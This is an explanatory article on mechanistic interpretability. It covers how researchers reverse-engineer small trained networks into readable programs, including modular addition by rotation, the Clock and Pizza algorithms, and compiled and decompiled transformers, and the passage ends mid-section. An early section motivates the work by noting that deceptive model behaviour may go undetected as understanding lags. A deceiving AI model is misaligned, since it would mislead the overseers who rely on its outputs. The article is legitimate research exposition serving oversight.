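# Reverse-engineering small neural networks into programs, and whether it can scale

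## What it means to explain a trained network as a program

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding in many small steps. The multipliers, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. A trained network may have ten weights or hundreds of billions. Its makers can inspect every weight, but for most networks they cannot say how the weights together produce a translation or the next word of a sentence.

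Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by tracing how its parts produce its outputs. Its most ambitious aim is to rewrite the network as a program that a person can read and a computer can run in the network's place. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. The program might be in a common language such as Python, or in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer (the design behind today's language models). It is still an open question whether people can rewrite networks of modest size this way, whether AI systems can do it for them, and whether success on small networks carries over to large ones.

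### Where the aim comes from

This line of research goes back largely to Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined parts of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, neuron by neuron. It argued that small groups of connected neurons, called circuits, carry out algorithms that a person can read from the weights. Olah's slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network and showed a code listing in which variables such as "is_dog" and "is_wheel" had question marks for definitions.

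*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) loosely compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled binary, a comparison that is still in use. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, discarding the variable names and comments. A reverse engineer works back from the instructions to something readable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared the weights to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the network's intermediate values to the contents of memory.

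In a talk called *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah also noted that software developers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes from an objective to the weights with nothing like source code in between. Someone reverse-engineering a trained network therefore can't assume, as someone decompiling a binary can, that a readable original once existed.

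People want such programs mainly for safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as the gap widens between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. A program lets people reason about a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes further, hoping that a deep enough understanding of a network would let people verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations they did not foresee.

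### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Small networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, the layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums.

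A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step. It keeps a list of activations, called the hidden state, which starts at zero. At each item, the new state is ReLU(A × old state + B × item), and after the last item the output is C × final state, where A, B and C are tables of weights. These steps fully define the recurrent networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models. One of them is trained to find the position of the second largest of ten numbers. It has 16 hidden neurons, so A has 256 weights, B has 16 and C has 160, for a total of 432.

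A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as the entry for that position's token in a lookup table. Each layer adds its results to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information, and which does no processing of its own.

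Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, each of which moves information from one position to another. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes information from those positions in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies ReLU or a smoother similar function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, a table of weights converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

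Researchers commonly grade a language model by its perplexity, where lower is better. They take the probability the model gave to each token that came next, average the logarithms, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four candidates.

 

The best-known circuit in transformers is the induction head, which lets a model repeat sequences of tokens from earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mr" again. A head in the first layer has already recorded at each position the token just before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries the record "Mr". A head in the second layer gives a high score to positions whose record matches the current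 token, and copies the token it finds there, "Dursley", into the prediction. The heads still picked out the right positions when the team ran them on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

Most neurons in larger networks are harder to label. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues trace such cases to superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a wheel) than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. In one layer they found a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition makes a network much harder to rewrite as a program, because a neuron no longer corresponds to a variable. If two connected neurons each represent five features, the single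 weight between them stands for 25 connections between features.

### A worked example

The function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, is simple enough to work through in full. It equals b + ReLU(a − b). When a is larger, ReLU(a − b) is the amount by which a exceeds b, and adding it to b gives a. When b is larger, the ReLU term is zero, which leaves b.

As a network this takes one neuron, with a weight of +1 on a and −1 on b. The output adds the neuron's activation, with weight +1, to b itself, which arrives over a direct connection with weight +1. The whole network is those four numbers. As code it is one line:

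`def f(a, b): return b + max(0, a - b)`

For the input (3, 5), the neuron's sum is −2, its activation is 0, and the output is 5 + 0 = 5. For (5, 3), the sum is 2, the activation is 2, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

Doubling the neuron's incoming weights to +2 and −2 and halving its outgoing weight to 0.5 does not change the function. On (5, 3), the activation becomes 4, half of that is 2, and the output is still 5. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(c × x) equals c × ReLU(x). Infinitely many lists of weights therefore compute the same function, so the size of a single weight means little by itself. ARC rescales neurons until the weights from the input are +1 or −1, which makes the tables easier to read without changing the function.

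### Matching and explaining

Swapping a and b gives another valid formula, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A program that uses this formula could replace the network above, since the two agree on every possible input. But it would not correctly describe how the network works, because the network's neuron is active when a is larger, while the program's ReLU term is active when b is larger.

A program matches a network if it does as well on the task, even by a different method. It reproduces the network's steps if its intermediate values correspond to activations in the network. Accounting for the network's accuracy goes further, and means deducing from the weights how often the network is right.

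A small defect in the example shows what that last requirement adds. Suppose the neuron's outgoing weight is 0.99, as it might well be after training. The output is then too low by 0.01 × (a − b) whenever a is larger. If an answer counts as right when it is within 0.05 of the true maximum, the network fails exactly when a exceeds b by more than 5. For a and b drawn evenly from 0 to 10, that happens 12.5% of the time, so we can calculate that the accuracy is 87.5% without any test runs. Someone who had read the network as "max" would have described its steps almost correctly but couldn't have explained why it fails on one input in eight.

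A lookup table can reproduce a network's outputs, but it contains no steps to compare with the network's. The table needs a hundred rows to give the maximum of two digits from 0 to 9, and ten billion rows for ten digits. Olah's main argument for programs is that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values, while code describes behaviour over the whole space without growing along with it.

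Copying the weights into code has the opposite defect. *Transformers for software engineers*, a blog post by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, sets out most of a GPT-3-style transformer in a modest amount of ordinary code. To behave like GPT-3, that code would also need the model's 175 billion weights as constants. The copy would reproduce every step exactly but explain nothing. Elhage and his co-authors came close to this situation with one-layer, attention-only transformers. They could convert the weights into tables showing which earlier tokens make which next tokens more likely. In their view, no algorithmic mystery remained, but the tables were far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

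The length of a program therefore matters, and that length has to include its constants. It is less clear how short the program must be. Olah warns against expecting a brief answer, and thinks reverse-engineering a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated piece of software.

The 432-weight network shows that matching a network can fall far short of explaining it. The network gives the right position 95.3% of the time. After studying it, ARC's researchers built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that reaches 99%. They still do not claim to understand the trained one. They could not pair most of its neurons with neurons in their own design, and they could not deduce the 95.3% from its weights as well as they could estimate it by running samples. Their test for full understanding, surprise accounting, is stricter still. It counts, in bits, what an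 explanation assumes and what it leaves unexplained.

### Ablation and replacement

Since outputs alone cannot settle whether a program follows a network's steps, researchers intervene on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers remove a part of the network, often by multiplying its activation by zero, or overwrite it with another value, and see what changes. If the one neuron in the original max network is set to zero, the network always returns b, so it still gives 5 on (3, 5) but gives 3 on (5, 3). Deleting the ReLU term from b + ReLU(a − b) has the same effect, but deleting it from a + ReLU(b − a) leaves a, which is 3 on the first pair and 5 on the second. The ablation therefore distinguishes two programs that give the same output on every input. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean this kind of agreement under intervention.

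Ablation is better at showing that a part matters than at showing what it computes. Its results also depend on which inputs are tested. Someone who tested only (3, 5) would conclude that the neuron does nothing.

In a replacement test, researchers replace part of a network with a program, leave the rest running, and measure the change in performance. Early work on InceptionV1 took a related approach, in which researchers set weights by hand to rebuild the neurons that detect curves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these neurons with the originals on synthetic curves and reports that their activations roughly agree across a range of radii and orientations.

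A good score on a replacement test means little until it is compared with the score from deleting the component. Suppose a language model's perplexity rises from 20 to 21 when a program replaces one attention head. If deleting the head raises perplexity to 30, the program captures most of what the head contributes. If deleting the head also raises it to only 21, the test doesn't show that the program captures anything.

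The result of a replacement test also depends on how much of the network is replaced. Replacing the entire max network with a + ReLU(b − a) leaves performance unchanged, even though the program gets the network's steps wrong. Replacing only the neuron with the program's ReLU term changes the output on (5, 3) from 5 to 3. The test checks only whether the program matches the input-output behavior of the part it replaces, so a perfect score doesn't show that the steps inside that part are the same.

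## Networks trained on one task and taken apart by hand

Researchers have come closest to reading a whole trained network as a program when the network is small and does one mathematical task. The best-known example does modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 3 + 6 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a transformer that adds modulo 113. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and its vectors are 128 numbers long. In total, it has a little under 230,000 weights.

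The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The jump made the network a good candidate for reverse-engineering, since memorised answers would not have helped with pairs outside the training set.

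### Addition by rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The lookup table at the network's input turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values together to get the point at angle w(a + b), following two identities from school trigonometry:

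cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights in the network give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step needs only weighted sums. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of p. The wrap-around takes no extra step, because a full turn of the circle returns to the same point.

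With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6, each unit is a seventh of a turn, so 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 is at (0.62, −0.78). The angle-addition identities give (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2, so answer 2 scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62, answers 0 and 4 score −0.22, and answers 5 and 6 score −0.90.

At p = 113 the points are close together, and the closest wrong answers score about 0.998. The network exponentiates its scores to turn them into probabilities, so with a gap that small it would have to multiply them by thousands to make the right answer clearly more probable. That would take large weights, which its training penalised. Adding several frequencies together widens the gap with smaller weights. At k = 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990, so its total is far below the right answer's. An answer that is off by 16 scores well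 at both (0.994 and 0.961), but a third frequency, k = 52, lowers its total.

The network uses five frequencies. Leaving aside how heavily it weights each one, its method fits in a few lines of Python:

```
def add_mod_113(a, b):
    score = [0] * 113
    for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):
        w = 2 * pi * k / 113
        x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)
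        for c in range(113):
            score[c] += x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c)
    return score.index(max(score))
```

The single line `return (a + b) % 113` gives the same answers as the network, but nothing in it corresponds to the network's activations. Researchers can check x, y and the scores in the longer program against those activations.

### The evidence for the rotation reading

Some of the checks need only the weights. Nanda and colleagues decomposed the lookup table into waves (a Fourier transform) and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and that later parts of the network used only five of those significantly. The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size.

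Other tests compare the network's activations with the formulas. Each x and y in the program corresponds to a particular weighted sum of neurons, and the predicted formula explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in each of these ten sums. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Two of the four attention heads do part of the multiplying, because they multiply what they move by a proportion that depends on the input. The other two seem only to enlarge the values from the lookup table.

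The team then altered parts of the network and measured the change in loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity and starts at 0.00000024 for the intact network. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the team removed the ten sums and kept the rest of the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

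This is strong evidence that the network works by rotation. The improvement in loss shows that the leftover activity does not help the network add, but it also means that the cleaned-up formula outperforms the network it describes. Scores built from the five cosines alone account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores and give about a fifth of its loss. The account therefore explains why the network gets its answers right, but not why its loss is as high as it is. It also leaves out 79 neurons, and the formulas for the other 433 are curves fitted to the neurons' activity, which is weaker than deriving their behaviour from their weights.

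Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) trained on modular addition with pictures in place of numbers.

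Reverse-engineering the network also led to an explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues took saved versions of the network from earlier in training and deleted either the five frequencies or everything else from each. They found that the rotation method had grown steadily between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass. Accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved during that period, so the outputs alone could not have revealed this growth. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

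### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that very similar small transformers can add modulo p by different methods. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one standard and one with attention held constant, so that it mixed all positions equally whatever the input. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard network then used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. The network with constant attention could not use attention to multiply, so it learned a method that does not require multiplying the inputs.

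They call this method the Pizza. It starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line it is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices. Absolute values are enough for that, and two ReLU neurons can produce one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle of the line, and answer c ends up with the score

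|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock. With p = 7 and k = 1, the Clock gives answer 2 a score of 1 for both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1. The Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. When two numbers sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint falls close to the centre and the method barely works. The network makes up for this by using several circles at once, each of which handles different pairs poorly. Cut down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

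The score of the right answer depended on a − b in the network with constant attention but not in the standard network. Zhong and colleagues also compared how the scores respond to a small change in a's vector and to the same change in b's. The two responses match in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

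One of their results should make readers cautious about this whole literature. On a single circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still accounted for about 75%. Circles in the lookup table don't distinguish the two methods either. An analyst who knew only the Clock could therefore have found considerable evidence for it in a network that doesn't use it.

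Networks can also fall between the two methods. The team added a parameter that varies attention from constant to full, then trained many networks at different settings and widths. Below a fairly sharp threshold, most networks used the Pizza, and above it most used the Clock. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks near the threshold may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

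Many of the networks did neither cleanly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the team's test for circular lookup tables, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In other networks, the numbers lay along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study. Their test was strict, and some networks that failed it still showed signs of the Pizza, so the share without any explanation is probably smaller than these figures suggest, though still large for a task that one line of code can do.

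*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm to cover the variants. The Clock and the Pizza can be described as two algorithms or as two versions of one, depending on how much detail the description has to keep. They are different algorithms if the description is a program whose intermediate values must match the network's activations.

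### A disputed explanation

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule that combines any two into a third and lets every element be undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining means doing one reordering after another. In S5 the result can depend on which reordering comes first, so points on a circle cannot represent all of it.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the rotation method to such groups. A representation of a group assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Rotations of a circle, for example, are a representation of modular addition. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and favours the answer whose matrix fits the product.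 Chughtai took apart by hand a network trained on S5, then used his findings to automate the analysis of many more.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a different account of networks trained on S5 and on S6, the 720 reorderings of six objects. The work began with time spent staring at weights and activations. Each input's contribution to one neuron took only a handful of distinct values, depending on which coset of a 20-element subgroup of S5 the input belonged to. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which it divides the larger group, here six blocks of 20. Almost every neuron followed the cosets of some subgroup in this way.

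In S5, a typical block contains the 24 reorderings that send one particular object to one particular place. The two inputs' contributions to a neuron cancel when the combined reordering is in the neuron's block, so the neuron stays near zero. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of answers outside the block relative to those inside. On this reading, the network finds the answer by elimination, with each active neuron ruling out its block, and the description involves no matrix multiplication.

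*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) finds the coset account incomplete. Many different sets of weights would make the two contributions cancel on the right block, and the account does not specify which the network has. To make the account precise enough to guarantee a minimum accuracy, the paper has to assume constraints on the weights that the trained networks do not closely satisfy, and the resulting guarantees are too weak to be informative.

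The observation that the neurons follow cosets still holds. But the explanation looked convincing only until an attempt to calculate something from it showed how much was missing. Variance explained and ablations might not have revealed the gap, because an explanation can be right about every pattern it mentions and still be too imprecise to imply that the network works.

### Curve detectors rebuilt from an idea

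Researchers picked the tasks for the networks above for their clean mathematics. But InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs, and its ten curve-detecting neurons are a small part of the network. *Curve Detectors* presents them as a good test case because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accept, and artificial curves are easy to generate.

*Curve Circuits* explains how the network builds its curve detectors. Early edge filters combine into line detectors, which combine into detectors for rough curves and then for cleaner ones. Each curve detector takes positive input from earlier detectors for lines or curves that lie along its own curve. One of the researchers wrote a short Python program that used this idea to set the weights of an empty network without copying the trained ones. The resulting network had hundreds of neurons in five layers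 and around 50,000 weights.

A short program can set that many weights because the circuit is repetitive. The ten detectors are nearly identical except for their angle, and so are many of the neurons that feed them. Someone who understands one orientation therefore understands most of the others, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Circuits without such a symmetry would not allow this reduction.

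The hand-built and trained detectors agree on synthetic curves, but colour and texture easily disrupt the hand-built ones and not the trained ones. Some of the trained weights must therefore do something that the idea leaves out. The rebuild shows that the idea is enough to detect simple curves, but the claim that the trained neurons work the same way rests on the separate reading of their weights. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features, later uncovered further curve detectors in the early layers, beyond the ten neurons, that had not been visible in any single neuron.

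### A logic solver and a set of axioms

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) tried to define in advance what an interpretation must achieve. Their network, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, decides whether a logical formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. Each formula has ten clauses of two terms each and uses up to five variables. The team trained the network on 60% of two million formulas, half of which could be made true, and it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

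The first layer works as a parser. At the second term of each clause, attention goes mainly to that term and the one before it, so the network collects the whole clause at a single position. The second layer uses those positions to evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false. Five variables have only 32 assignments, so trying them is feasible without the fast general methods that exist for this problem. However, the computation the network's method requires would double with each added variable.

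Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first layer but not the second, so the team used software to fit decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to the second layer's behaviour. A fitted tree can accurately describe what a component does without showing how the weights do it.

Their axioms treat the interpretation as a program whose steps line up with the parts of the network. One set of functions translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The program then has to pass four tests:

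| | Does the program's value agree with the network's? | Does the network's answer stay the same if the program's value goes in? |
|---|---|---|
| One step, given the network's own values as input | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps from the start up to that point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

Each test must succeed on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. Researchers can estimate ε by running the test on sample inputs, without needing the correct answers. The lower row matters because errors can build up. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of inputs, every step looks good on its own, but the whole chain could fail on as many as 10%.

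By this standard, the evidence from the work on modular addition is incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared individual parts of the network with individual parts of the explanation, and replaced parts one kind at a time, but never ran the explanation from the start and let its errors accumulate. They report evidence that their interpretation satisfies the four axioms, though they do not think satisfying them will always be sufficient. Their analysis also leaves out the network's behaviour at positions that do not affect the final answer. They concede that the axioms cannot be used to judge whether a program is readable, which they consider subjective and dependent on the domain.

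### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. DRC(3,3), a network trained to play the game, has three recurrent layers that run three times for every move. It learned by trial and error, with no search procedure built in, but it still benefits from extra time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that its success rate improves by 4.7% if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move.

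*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) looked for plans in the network using probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to predict future moves from activations. The plans they found have a causal effect on what the network does. Probes alone could not have established this, since, as Palumbo and colleagues note, a probe may pick up information that has no influence on the output. The study also links the benefit of extra time to pacing, in which the network makes moves that bring no progress while it continues to compute.

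*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the network builds the plan. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel holds one activation per grid square. Many channels directly represent the tendency to move in one direction from each square, either soon or later. The kernels, small tables of weights that combine activations from neighbouring squares, extend these path fragments from one square to the next. Applying them repeatedly makes the path longer, which fits the finding that more steps of computation help.

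This is the most ambitious of the hand analyses in one respect, because the network had no algorithm with a known mathematical form to rediscover. It is also the least complete as a program. The paper claims to have "substantially" reverse-engineered the plan representation and the mechanisms that construct it, and it describes many, but not all, of the channels as path channels. Earlier probing work had suggested, on qualitative grounds, that the network searches from both ends of a path. The paper explains which parts carry a plan and how they extend it, but it does not provide a program that someone could run in the network's place to see which levels it fails.

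### Chosen tasks, labour and the stopping point

Most of these successes depended on mathematics worked out long before the networks existed, and an analyst can choose the wrong piece of it. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers studying modular multiplication did this by using the wrong decomposition. Networks learn to multiply modulo p about as readily as they learn to add, but their weights seemed to involve every frequency at once, and researchers took the method to be different from addition and harder to interpret.

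If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number modulo p. Modulo 7, that number can be 3, with 3 = 3¹, 6 = 3³ and 4 = 3⁴. Multiplying 3 by 6 means adding the exponents 1 and 3, which gives 3⁴, or 4. Once researchers label each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clean groups. The network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. The weights were just as orderly before anyone found the right labels, so failing to read a network is poor evidence that it has no readable structure.

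For the same reason, a network's size is a bad guide to how hard it is to understand. The modular addition transformer has more than 500 times as many weights as ARC's 432-weight network for finding the second largest number, yet researchers understand it much better. Results on tasks with rich and familiar mathematical structure probably make hand analysis look more powerful than it would be on a typical small network.

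Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took significant manual effort, that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that larger models seem to require automation. Once a method is known, some of the work can be reused. Chughtai and colleagues could automate their analysis after doing one network by hand, and Zhong and colleagues can sort trained networks into Clocks and Pizzas by computing a couple of numbers. But such tools can only detect algorithms that somebody has already identified, and Zhong and colleagues list finding unfamiliar ones systematically as an open problem.

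Researchers also don't agree on when an analysis is finished. Nobody has established how much of the variance a formula should explain. Explaining 95% seemed close to complete for modular addition, but the wrong formula explained 75% on a Pizza network. The axioms for the logic solver are an improvement because they replace a general impression with an error rate, but the analyst still chooses how to divide up the network, which inputs to sample and how large an ε to accept.

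## Extracting programs automatically

A fully automatic method would take the weights of any network of a certain kind and return a program, even if nobody had seen the algorithm before. Such a method is hard to check, because for most trained networks nobody knows which program it should return. Researchers have therefore often written a program first and then built a network that runs it.

### Programs compiled into weights

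*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language with two types of variable. One is a list with one value for each position in the input. The other, called a selector, is a table with one entry for each pair of positions. The built-in lists are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers, starting at 0. Arithmetic on the values at a single position corresponds to an MLP layer. A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head.

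Select compares a value at each position with the values at all positions and records yes or no for each comparison in a selector, a table with one row per position. Aggregate then averages, row by row, the values at the positions marked yes. For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` marks the earlier positions in each position's row. If an input's three positions hold 10, 20 and 30, aggregating them with this selector gives 0, 10 and 15. The first result is 0 by default because no position comes before it, and the third is the average of 10 and 20.

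Four lines are enough to sort a list of different numbers. This program is slightly adapted from one by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target  = selector_width(smaller)
pick    = select(target, indices, ==)
result  = aggregate(pick, tokens)
```

`selector_width` counts the yes answers in each row. In the list 30, 10, 20, two numbers are smaller than 30, none is smaller than 10 and one is smaller than 20, so `target` is 2, 0, 1. For each place in the output, the third line marks the number that belongs there and the fourth line fetches it. The program fails if a number is repeated, because both copies have the same target and another place stays empty.

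Tracr is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It first works out which operations depend on which and lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. It then converts each single-position operation into a small block of neurons and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, arranges the blocks in layers, and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. One program that Lindner and colleagues compiled computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer.

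Anyone testing an interpretability method on such a network can compare the method's explanation with the program that went into the compiler.

### Decompilers that learn from examples

Tracr can also mass-produce training data. A researcher generates random RASP programs, compiles them, and trains a second network to predict each program from the compiled network's weights. In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) did this with three kinds of network. Some were unmodified Tracr networks. Others were Tracr networks with the residual stream compressed to half as many dimensions, so variables had to share them. The rest had the same compressed shape, but Baker trained all their weights from random starting values to imitate a compiled network.

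| Networks to decompile | Networks in the dataset | Program tokens predicted correctly | Whole programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate a compiled network | 71,000 | 60% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell as the weights became more like those of ordinary networks. The datasets also shrank, because each trained example took minutes to compute, and the decompilers overfitted on the smaller sets, which may explain part of the fall. But the last group was easier to decompile than truly ordinary networks would be. Baker trained those networks to reproduce the output of every block in the compiled network, so they had to follow the program's steps as well as give its answers.

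The token scores may understate how much the decompilers recovered, because a decompiler that missed a line also lost credit for the lines after it. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports much better results on compiled networks. Thurnherr and Riesen adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to take weight matrices as input instead of sound, and trained it on about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler writes a program one token at a time and can use its earlier choices when making later ones. Baker's could not, which probably explains some of the difference.

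The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. The abstract's figure of more than 30% exact matches comes from a run in which the decompiler saw the correct program up to each token it had to predict. Only 41% of the outputs in that run computed the right function.

Matching, as the opening section used the term, means computing the same function, and it is easier than it sounds when the programs are random. In a sample from the training data, about 60% of the programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% were duplicates as text. Many of the mismatches are harmless, such as taking the absolute value of a number that can never be negative. Langosco, Baker and colleagues also worked on recovering programs from Tracr networks in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated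 Interpretability* (2024).

These results don't show that a decompiler would work on ordinary networks. A compiled network is close to its source code in another notation. Its weights are mostly zeros, its variables sit in separate dimensions, and it has no layer norm, a rescaling step that standard transformers apply before each layer. Baker points out that one could write an exact decompiler for Tracr's output without machine learning, but that it would be of little use on anything else. Thurnherr and Riesen describe trained weights as dense and unstructured compared with compiled ones. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles, which rules it out for large models unless that ratio falls.

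Even with better training data, someone would have to check each program against the network, because a learned decompiler outputs a program for any weights it receives, whether or not the program is correct.

### From hidden states to Python

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, worked with trained networks from the start. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), applies to recurrent networks and writes its results in Python. It builds on older research that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. If a network's hidden states fall into distinct clusters, each cluster can serve as a state. The resulting table can be correct but unreadable because it needs a row for every combination, so MIPS tries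 to replace it with a formula.

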